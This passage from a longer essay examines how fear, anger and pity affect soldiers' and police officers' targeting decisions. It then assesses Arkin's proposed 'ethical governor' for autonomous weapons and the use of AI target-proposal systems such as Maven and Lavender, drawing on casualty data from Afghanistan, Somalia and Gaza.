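The Dutch psychologists Arne Nieuwenhuys and Raôul Oudejans studied the problem in a pilot study, *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), in which seven officers faced an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges. When the opponent shot back, the officers moved faster, aimed worse and blinked more often. Their eyes were therefore closed for more of the time, which would reduce the information they had, although seven people are too few to settle much.

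For *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), they and a colleague tested 36 police officers. Suspects appeared suddenly on video and either drew a gun and fired or surrendered unarmed. In the frightening version, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. With the cannon on, they were more inclined to shoot and more often shot suspects who were surrendering. They also responded faster to armed suspects and aimed less accurately. Their eye movements did not appear to change. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see than on the visual evidence.

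This fits a lower threshold for shooting better than a reduced ability to tell who is a threat. It also resembles the scenario fulfilment that Navy specialists suspected aboard the Vincennes, though here the experimenters could control whether the officers were afraid. Bad aim is a separate problem, because it makes a frightened officer more dangerous to bystanders even when he has correctly identified his target.

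In another experiment, a suspect approached police officers with either a harmless plastic knife or an electrical one. The officers shot earlier at the man with the electrical knife, but their estimates of how far away he was did not change, according to *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*. When they only had to say aloud at what point they would shoot, the threat did not affect their timing. That could matter for people who authorise an attack and leave the shooting to someone else, but an officer at a command post is in a very different situation from one facing a man with a knife.

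These results seem to contradict the test of 79 American soldiers, in which the threat of an electric shock had no significant effect on either measure. The difference may be that the soldiers were shocked for making a mistake, which gave them a reason to be careful, while the police officers were in danger from an armed suspect and had a reason to act quickly. A lower threshold may be a sensible response to that danger, however terrible for the person surrendering. In that case, a drone operator who is in no danger would have less reason to shoot early, as Bradley Strawser predicted, even if the operator were no calmer by temperament.

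Fear also affects choices short of shooting. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, found that the more anxious officers were during an arrest, the worse they communicated and the less proportionate their force was. A soldier at a checkpoint who communicates badly may shoot a driver who would have stopped if he had understood the order.

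Training may also help. *Response Inhibition and Shooting Performance Under Threat* describes an earlier experiment in which fairly brief practice at holding back a response reduced the number of civilians that participants shot in a simulation. The participants were not under threat, however, so the experiment did not test whether the training still helps when people are afraid.

### Soldiers who held fire

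The surveys and experiments looked for emotions that make people shoot. Evidence for emotions that stop them comes mostly from soldiers' own accounts.

In his essay *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, George Orwell describes going out one morning during the Spanish Civil War to snipe at the trenches of Franco's forces. A man jumped up and ran along the top of the parapet, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admits that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own lines, but says he held back partly because he had come to shoot at "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

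Like the British soldiers at Anzio, Orwell spared a lawful target. His choice depended on a detail he could see from about a hundred yards. It also depended on the man posing no immediate danger to him, and on Orwell having other reasons to leave.

In *Army of None* (2018), former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes being part of a sniper team that hid on a mountainside near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in 2004. A girl of about five or six walked a long loop around the team with some goats, and the men later realised that she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters soon arrived. Scharre argues that the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was scouting for the enemy, though some lawyers would dispute that. He says nobody in the team raised the idea. When the men later discussed what to do if it happened again, they talked about ways to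 detain and search a person.

On another occasion Scharre had his rifle trained on a man he suspected of reporting the team's position. He listened and heard him singing to his goats. Hesitating improved discrimination in this case because it gave Scharre time to learn more about the man. With the girl, the same reluctance to shoot exposed the team to an attack.

Three or four stories cannot show how often soldiers hold fire. The people who tell them are thoughtful writers, and soldiers who fired in similar circumstances have less reason to publish an account. Orwell thought his story proved little, because such things happen all the time in war. He may have been right that they are common, but no army records how often its soldiers decide not to fire.

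A small number of soldiers in the brigade in Iraq reported restraining others. Before the training, 34 soldiers said they had seen a unit member mistreat a noncombatant, and 20 said they had stopped one from doing so. Afterwards, 12 reported seeing mistreatment and 12 reported stopping it. The two questions were separate, so some of the 20 may not be among the 34. Still, intervention was evidently not rare when other soldiers were there to see what was happening, and a soldier who works alone has no comrade to stop him.

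For the ICRC's *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), Fiona Terry and Brian McQuinn brought together research on the armies of Australia and the Philippines and on armed groups in Colombia, Mali and South Sudan to find out where such restraint comes from. A 2004 ICRC study had advised trainers to teach the law as firm rules and rely less on appeals to moral values. Terry and McQuinn concluded that the law works better in combination with the values behind it, once soldiers have made those values part of their identity.

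They also found that formal lessons compete with what soldiers learn from one another. An army can teach the Geneva Conventions in a classroom while its soldiers learn contempt for the enemy through marching songs and initiation rituals. In loosely organised groups, such as young men who guard cattle in South Sudan, elders and religious figures may have more influence than any commander. The ethics training in Iraq is consistent with this, because soldiers heard the message from their own leaders and discussed it with the people they fought beside.

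The study is better evidence about attitudes than about deaths, because researchers could ask soldiers what they would do but could seldom check what they had done. It does suggest that restraint isn't purely instinctive. If restraint comes mainly from leaders, comrades and training, a drone unit could develop much of it too. Restraint that comes from seeing an enemy as a fellow human, as Orwell did when he saw a soldier holding up his trousers, is harder to reproduce.

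### Restraint by order in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, NATO deliberately tried to add friction. In May 2009 American aircraft bombed the village of Granai, and estimates of civilian deaths ranged from 26 to 140. In a tactical directive on 2 July, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, told leaders at every level to scrutinise and limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops kept the right to defend themselves. McChrystal acknowledged that the restrictions put them at greater risk, but argued that killing civilians would turn the population against NATO and lose the war.

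A patrol that came under fire from a house would once have called for a bomb. Now it might have to pull back, or wait and watch the building. This raised the threshold for striking a house, and patrols that waited sometimes learned who was inside.

The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths and the website iCasualties counted foreign soldiers killed.

| People killed | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
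|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians, by international and Afghan government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, by air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Civilians, by insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
| Foreign soldiers | 295 | 521 | 711 |

Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by more than two-thirds in two years, although the war was growing. By the US Air Force's figures, aircraft released roughly 5,000 weapons in both 2008 and 2010, so each weapon killed far fewer civilians on average. One would expect this if crews and ground commanders were choosing different targets or checking them more carefully. McChrystal was not responsible for the whole decline, because it began before July 2009 and his predecessor had issued a similar directive in 2008. Reinforcements may also have helped, since larger patrols need less air support.

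The directive did not make Afghan civilians safer overall, because insurgents killed many more of them. Critics could argue that some of those insurgents survived only because NATO held its fire. But in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), the political scientist Luke Condra and colleagues found evidence that in an average Afghan district, an incident in which NATO forces killed or injured two civilians led to about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. If so, restraint prevented some attacks, even if it allowed others.

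Many soldiers blamed the directive for the rising number of military deaths. The totals are weak evidence for this, because the foreign force also more than doubled between early 2009 and late 2010. Roadside bombs caused most of the deaths, and a rule about bombing houses had little effect on those. But some soldiers may still have died because they had to wait for permission, and the totals would not show this.

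On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed American trainers and Afghan troops near the village of Ganjgal. The trainers called repeatedly for artillery and air support, but officers at a command post refused or delayed it. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later, along with several Afghans. Some survivors blamed McChrystal's new directive restricting such support. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the command post, since the directive allowed fire in support of troops in such danger. Both may be partly right, because a rule requiring caution can make a hesitant officer more cautious than its author intended. Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal, revised the directive in August 2010 and forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval.

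Rules of engagement can also cause the anger that leads soldiers to mistreat civilians. In the Army's 2006 survey in Iraq, 46 per cent of soldiers said they had been in a threatening situation where the rules kept them from responding. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General found in 2007 that this was one of nine experiences that could each statistically explain why soldiers insulted noncombatants more as a tour went on. The others included being ambushed and seeing dead Americans, so the rules may simply have caused the most frustration in the most dangerous places.

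## The argument over machines without emotions since 2007

The US Army's 2006 survey in Iraq led a general to order ethics training. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, drew the more radical conclusion that war puts people in conditions no human can handle, and that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin took the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007) announced his first report that October. Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) quotes Arkin describing the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

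Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives six reasons why robots might do better than human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target's identity is unclear. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. Its designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgement. It need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, which Arkin thinks contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. Before firing, it can combine information from more sources than a person could, and do so faster. A robot in a mixed team could also monitor the soldiers and report violations, and its presence alone might improve their behaviour.

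### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and two colleagues turned part of this design into software. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the weapons and the part of the robot's software that proposes actions. It can allow a proposed attack, change the weapon or the aim, or block the attack, but it cannot start one.

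Laws and orders enter the governor as constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. A constraint includes a plain-language explanation, its legal or military origin, an on/off switch, and a logical formula. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war go into a permanent store, and the design requires two-key permission to change them. Constraints from the rules of engagement go into a temporary store and change with each mission.

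When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works through five steps.

1. It collects evidence. The robot's perception software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a number for how certain the label is.
2. It compares that number with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the number is too low, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better view.
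3. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.
4. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires an attack, the governor blocks it.
5. It estimates the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would destroy the target with the fewest deaths and the least damage to buildings. If the harm is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

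The fourth step makes the governor more restrained than the law requires. A soldier may shoot any lawful target unless something forbids it, but the governor also needs an order that requires the attack.

To decide how much harm is too great, the prototype used a table that rated each target's military importance from 1 to 5.

| Importance of the target | Greatest civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
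| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. The table reduces Sharkey's hard problem of proportionality, whether to strike at all, to looking up an answer. It allows any level of harm for the most important targets. But someone still has to decide in advance, without seeing the scene, how important a target is and what counts as "medium" harm.

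The team tested the governor only in simulation, with an armed drone that tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, in an area where it had permission to attack. The governor treated the cemetery as cultural property and blocked the strike. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. That risk was within the limit for a target of this importance, so the governor allowed the attack.

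The simulation correctly identified the enemy for the governor. The prototype showed that software can apply rules consistently to a scene already interpreted for it, but it did not test whether a robot could interpret the scene. The rule that saved the mourners protected the cemetery rather than the people in it. If the same group had been walking home along a road, that prohibition would not have applied, even if some of them were relatives who had never fought.

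In signal detection terms, the governor lets its users set a threshold as high as they like, but it does not improve sensitivity.

### Caution and recognition

Good evidence supports Arkin's argument about self-protection. In the Dutch experiment, police officers shot more surrendering suspects when a cannon could fire back at them, and a robot that its commander is willing to lose doesn't need to fire early to protect itself. Arkin (2015) adds that robots could find out whether someone is hostile in ways that would be too dangerous for a soldier. But a remote-controlled robot would offer the same advantage, so this argument supports keeping soldiers out of danger, not necessarily taking them out of the decision.

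Being cautious also means missing more combatants when a machine is bad at recognising targets. The hypothetical force from earlier, which considers 10 combatants and 90 civilians, shows how many more.

| Invented case | d′ | Combatants struck | Civilians struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline soldiers | 2.12 | 8 | 9 |
| Robot with equal sensitivity and a high threshold | 2.12 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot with poor sensitivity and a high threshold | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
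| Robot with poor sensitivity that must strike 8 combatants | 1.00 | 8 | 39 |

If the robot recognises people as well as soldiers do, a higher threshold saves eight civilians but lets four more combatants escape. If it recognises them badly, the same threshold makes it almost useless as a weapon. The commander would then be tempted to lower it, with terrible results.

Sharkey argues that robots will be bad at recognising people, whatever sensors they carry. Cameras and infrared sensors may establish that something is a human being but not much more, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Programmers also have no definition of a civilian that they could code, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Even with perfect vision, Sharkey says, a robot would lack the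 common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what it detected.

Sharkey makes the same criticism of the governor, which depends on other systems that nobody has developed yet. He says that by itself it could not tell a baby from a wounded soldier, or a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. He goes slightly too far when he adds that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype included a simple logic interpreter. But the interpreter could only combine statements it received, so his main point holds.

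In 2012 Sharkey thought robots might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within fifty years. That forecast has aged badly, since by 2023 Heller could describe object recognition as something machines already did particularly well. Machines that learn from examples also don't need a written definition of a civilian. But Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz point out in *Crimes of Dispassion* that somebody must first label the training images "enemy" or "terrorist". The software measures how closely a new image resembles the labelled ones, and that resemblance may have little to do with what the person in the image is doing or intends to do.

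Arkin largely agrees with Sharkey about what was missing. His 2010 paper lists five unsolved problems:

- turning treaties and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can reason with in real time
- ensuring that the robot's behaviour stays within ethical limits
- perceiving the difference between combatants and noncombatants
- adjusting the constraints after a violation
- making clear who is responsible for what the robot does

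In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin adds recognising wounded or surrendering people to the problems, and calls his work "baby-steps". In 2015 he recommended using lethal autonomous weapons only alongside soldiers, on narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding the demilitarised zone, and in wars between states where civilians are less likely to be present. He and Sharkey mainly disagree about whether these problems are a reason for more research or for a ban.

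Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, thinks emotion helps soldiers understand the people they face. It imagines a soldier who meets a frightened mother whose children are pointing toy guns at him. Because he has known fear and play himself, he can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, and hold fire.

Heller makes the scenario more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. The boys are fifteen, and there is fighting all around. Heller argues that this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake, and he cites a study in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. He also cites video game experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues in which students and members of the public mistakenly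 shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men. The players were equally good at telling armed from unarmed men of either race, but stereotypes lowered the level of certainty they needed before shooting a black man.

These studies make it likely that soldiers often fail to use the understanding that Human Rights Watch credits them with. The studies do not show how a machine would classify the boys. Heller accepts that some such situations will need a human. His claim that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers is a forecast.

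### Anger and mercy

Machines without emotions would lack mercy as well as rage. In his 2013 annual report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, granted that lethal autonomous robots would not act out of revenge, panic or spite. But he also argued, in a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, that people facing a machine cannot make an appeal, "futile or not", to the enemy's humanity. Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians.

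Human Rights Watch's objection is a prediction about civilian deaths, which evidence could in principle test. Heyns's objection concerns what people are owed even if the appeal would fail, so casualty counts could not settle it.

Heller answers Human Rights Watch's prediction by repeating that pity cannot save people mistaken for fighters, and adds that it often fails to save people soldiers know are civilians. He cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 places in conflict where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Mercy toward enemy soldiers can also cause harm, since a spared soldier may kill later, and an army that spared enough of them would lose the war.

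His point about mistakes also weakens Arkin's case. If most civilians die because someone misidentified them, removing anger would not save most of them. Removing fear might, because frightened people shoot on weaker evidence. The greatest gains would have to come from better recognition, a problem Arkin had not solved.

In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, a paper for a conference on AI ethics, Lim (2019) reconstructs the dignity argument against autonomous weapons in three steps: the weapons have no emotions, anything that kills without emotion kills disrespectfully, and disrespectful killing is wrong. He gives four reasons to reject the idea that emotion makes the moral difference.

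Lim first replies that someone under attack from the air may not care whether a person or a machine released the bomb. He is not fully satisfied with this reply, because a person can be humiliated without ever finding out. His second reply is that soldiers differ in how much they feel, and in battle they seldom have time to reflect on the gravity of killing. If respect required that, most killing by humans would lack respect too.

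Thirdly, emotion can cause wrongful killing. In Iraq in 2007, an American helicopter gunner mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. Lim quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests that the gunner's feelings at the time affected what he saw. Finally, Lim sees no reason in principle why machines could not have emotions.

The last reason does not help Arkin, since a machine capable of pity might also be capable of panic. I think the second is the strongest, because it applies to mercy as well as dignity. If soldiers rarely have time to feel mercy, it will rarely restrain them. But Lim's argument is about dignity, so even if he is right, compassion may still save some lives.

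On an ICRC blog, Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer at the University of the West of Scotland, makes a broader case for emotion. She accepts that emotions lead to revenge killings, but argues that people also need them to reason morally. Empathy and caution help a decision-maker notice what is unusual about a situation, and killing ought to be a difficult decision. She doubts that software would replace emotion with reason, because nobody can fully explain or predict what a complex AI system will do. She would still allow AI to support human decisions.

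If Wilson is right, emotion can improve discrimination as well as restraint. The 22 drone crew members who told Campo that something "did not feel right" about a target may be an example, since the feeling led them to ask more questions. But Wilson relies mostly on lawyers and philosophers, and the experiments with frightened police officers show strong emotion having the opposite effect. Mild unease might help people who have time to act on it, even if fear impairs the judgment of people who don't. Wilson's complaint about unpredictability applies better to systems that learn from data than to Arkin's governor, whose rules anyone could read.

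### Killing without passion

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage, fear and hatred have driven soldiers to murder, but object that Arkin's account omits cold, systematic killing. In the Second Boer War, the British organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared civilians from the land. The SS classified concentration camp prisoners with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by body count, which rewarded units for killing anyone they could call an enemy.

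Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in such killing. In Kelman's account, authority relieves people of the feeling that they are choosing, routine keeps their attention on the details of the task, and dehumanisation puts the victims outside ordinary morality. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons would strengthen all three. Operators would defer to a machine they did not fully understand, each person would handle a small technical part of the process, and the target would be a pattern in data.

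The history is good evidence that removing passion does not prevent atrocities. It is weaker evidence against autonomous weapons, because people did the killing in every one of these cases, and whatever pity they felt saved few of the victims. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that people constantly fall short, but reply that a person can at least recognise when to stop, a capacity machines lack entirely. They also say that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide.

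Heller would have people certify a weapon before its use instead of supervising each strike. Programmers and commanders would then make their decisions away from the noise, exhaustion and danger of combat. Renic and Schwarz see that distance as part of the problem, because the people setting the rules would deal only with categories. The Vietnam body count supports their worry, since calm officials far from the fighting helped create it.

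### Expectation, speed and a robot witness

The governor guards against scenario fulfilment by recalculating its evidence every time the robot proposes an attack, so new information can correct a mistaken label. On the Vincennes, the "F-14" label stayed on the screen even though the altitude data suggested it was wrong.

But software can contain expectations too. The Patriot computer that classified a British Tornado as a missile applied a definition that somebody had made too broad, and stress played no part in that classification. A governor on the Vincennes might also have fired if programmers had based its constraints on the ship's standing orders, which treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

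Arkin's argument about speed has a similar weakness. Combining more sources helps if they provide independent evidence, such as a flight plan to check against a radar track. Speed alone only makes the strike happen sooner. Renic and Schwarz note that autonomous weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, which leaves a human supervisor almost no chance to object. Faster processing also lets a force assess more people as possible targets, so more civilians can die even if the error rate falls.

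The proposal for a robot witness responds to a real problem, since many soldiers in the 2006 survey said they would not report a comrade who killed an innocent person. But the proposal has nothing to do with whether machines have emotions, and an unarmed camera could also record violations. Arkin lists the effect on squad cohesion among the objections to his work, and soldiers who distrusted the robot might leave it behind.

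### From bad soldiers to better machines

Arkin infers from the survey that machines could do better than soldiers, because soldiers sometimes behave unethically. Sharkey rejects this inference because a failure in people does not show that a technology will succeed, and he would rather spend the money on ethical training and accountability. The brigade in Iraq that reported less mistreatment after such training gives him some support, although that study had no control group.

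The survey also measures the wrong thing for Arkin's purpose. It covered insults, blows and damage to property, and a robot could avoid all of these and still bomb the wrong house. To show that robots would do better than soldiers, someone would have to give both the same targets and compare their mistakes. Arkin's team had only a simulation in which the targets were already identified.

Heller complains that critics compare real machines with ideal soldiers. Arkin makes the reverse mistake by comparing real soldiers with a machine that does not yet exist. He also repeats Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of soldiers fired, as evidence of human failings in battle. The figure is probably a guess, but if it were right it would weaken his argument, because most soldiers would have been holding back and robots would remove that reluctance.

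### Restraint without pity

A machine without pity can still show restraint. The governor spared the soldiers at the funeral without feeling anything for them. Programmers could go further than the law requires and forbid attacks on anyone who looks like a child, or on a lone soldier who poses no threat. Heller argues that a weapon programmed never to attack people it identifies as civilians would in effect disobey an unlawful order to attack them, which soldiers often fail to do.

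Arkin proposed a substitute for guilt. In his design, a number rises each time someone judges that the robot has committed an ethical violation, and when the number passes a limit, the robot can no longer use lethal force. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and objects to calling it guilt. He is right about the name, but the mechanism can still restrain the robot. Its more serious weakness is that it depends on people to report violations and responds only after the harm is done.

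A machine can follow a rule of restraint only if somebody foresaw the situation and the machine recognises it. Orwell held fire because a man was holding up his trousers as he ran, and no programmer is likely to have written a rule for that. Pity can lead a soldier to hold fire because of a detail nobody anticipated, though not reliably.

People can also remove a written rule. Each constraint in the governor has a switch, and two people with the right keys could change even the laws of war in its permanent store. Heyns recognised this when he said that robots would not deliberately make civilians suffer "unless specifically programmed to do so". A government that wants a massacre has to find soldiers willing to carry it out, and some may refuse. At My Lai, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got them out. Most soldiers there did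 not intervene, which supports Heller's scepticism about human disobedience, but in a fleet of identical machines with the same rules, no single machine would break from the rest as Thompson did.

An army could use the governor and still keep people in the decision, however. Because the governor can only block or modify an attack, it could be fitted to a weapon that a soldier controls. It would stop him from bombing a hospital but never fire on its own. Arkin suggested something close to this in 2015, when he proposed cruise missiles that could decide when not to strike and software that would advise soldiers on ethics. A governor on a soldier's weapon would add friction instead of removing it, but if it misread the scene, it could lock the weapon while he was under attack.

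## Targets proposed by AI in war, 2017 to 2026

Arkin's governor could only block attacks that other software had proposed. The software that armies have used in war since 2017 mostly proposes attacks itself and leaves people to block them. How much friction remains depends on how many proposals those people must check and on the rules their commanders have set.

The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search huge amounts of drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Palantir's Maven Smart System now covers most of the work between spotting a target and attacking it. By March 2026 every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon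 to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### How software proposes a target

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the system, drawing partly on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The process works roughly as follows.

1. Drones, satellites, radars and listening devices collect data.
2. Recognition software marks objects in the images, such as vehicles.
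3. The system puts these marks on one map, together with other intelligence.
4. It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
5. For each target, it suggests which unit should attack, with what weapon and from what direction.
6. People approve or reject the attack.
7. After the strike, the system processes damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

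Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude scans and summarises documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) notes that people select every target in the American military. Before the final approval, an analyst can also correct a label, and a military lawyer can have a site taken off the list. The time they have depends on the target. Planners choose fixed sites such as bases long in advance, and reviewers check them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, whereas a moving vehicle may be gone in minutes. Several approvals are little better than one if everybody relies on the same label. For example, if a building is wrongly marked as a naval base, a lawyer who relies on that label will consider whether it is lawful to bomb a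 naval base.

*What is Human in Judgment?* cites an American army corps in which 20 people using the targeting software Maven performed about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the larger cell's work was probably drudgery, but any of its members might have noticed that something was wrong.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data on Maven's recognition software that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models may do better. These figures can't be converted into d′, because they don't separate the tanks that Maven missed from the civilian trucks that it called tanks. They also measure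 only object recognition, and software that recognises a truck perfectly may still be unable to determine whether the driver is a fighter.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived at an air base in Somalia in December 2017, when the United States had been attacking the Islamist group al-Shabaab there for a decade. The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project is a main source for *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

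*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the same investigation, used records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
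|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from strikes being deadlier on average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

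Airwars gathers military statements, local news, photographs and social media posts about each strike, then grades the evidence. Its *US Forces in Somalia* grades a report of civilian deaths "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and American forces were probably active nearby, and "weak" if it has a single source. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths, but Airwars lists a minimum of 91 deaths graded fair or confirmed since 2007, so the comparison apparently includes some weaker claims. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries bomb Somalia and that Airwars may attribute some of their strikes to the United States.

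By early 2020, US Africa Command had admitted killing two civilians in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars put the number at between 71 and 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. The command had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses.

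The larger problem with the comparison is that the rules changed nine months before the software arrived. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who then commanded American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the "burden of proof" for choosing whom to attack had "changed dramatically" and that this led to strikes that would not have happened before. The military also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

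By Bolduc's account, people had set the lower threshold. He also said that the military treated any man of fighting age as a lawful target if he was with suspected al-Shabaab members in an area it considered friendly to the group. Better recognition software would not have protected a farmer who met that description, and he would have been in greater danger if Maven had spotted him more reliably.

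Strikes had started to increase before Maven could have had any effect. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, American strikes in Yemen and Somalia together more than tripled in Trump's first year in office. Most of that year came before Maven arrived. The "before" period in Shabibi's comparison includes about nine months under the looser rules, so it is not a clean baseline for measuring the effect of the rules or the software.

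Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to Palantir, which told him that its technology protects civilians. But these figures could not have revealed a modest benefit. If Maven had cut harm per strike by a fifth while the new rules doubled it, harm per strike would still have risen by 60 per cent. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. It also has not published how long people spent checking Maven's detections.

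### The Barisha strike

One strike in Syria shows in more detail what the software did. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the American cameras were pointing at the compound. About 300 metres away, two men were driving their friend Barakat home after all three had spent the day working at an olive press.

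According to Shabibi, Maven detected the vehicle carrying Barakat and his two friends after the Americans watching the video had missed it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

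If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A commander in the middle of a dangerous raid made the fatal judgement that the people inside were a threat, though nobody has said how Maven labelled the vehicle on his screen. Without the software, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Better detection increased the number of things the Americans considered attacking, but nothing in the account suggests that it gave them more information about who was inside the vehicle.

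### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel used AI on a much larger scale in Gaza after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. A system called the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender identifies people it rates as likely members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its officers had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new software produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In early November 2023 the military said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in 27 days.

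Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. According to the outlets' April 2024 article, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had approved this use after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90 per cent were correct.

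An error rate of 10 per cent would mean up to 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. In a population of more than two million, that is a false-alarm rate below 0.2 per cent. As with the Patriot batteries, a rate that would look excellent in a laboratory still produces many wrong targets. The 10 per cent figure is the army's own estimate, based on its own view of who counted as a militant. Being on the list did not mean that a person was killed.

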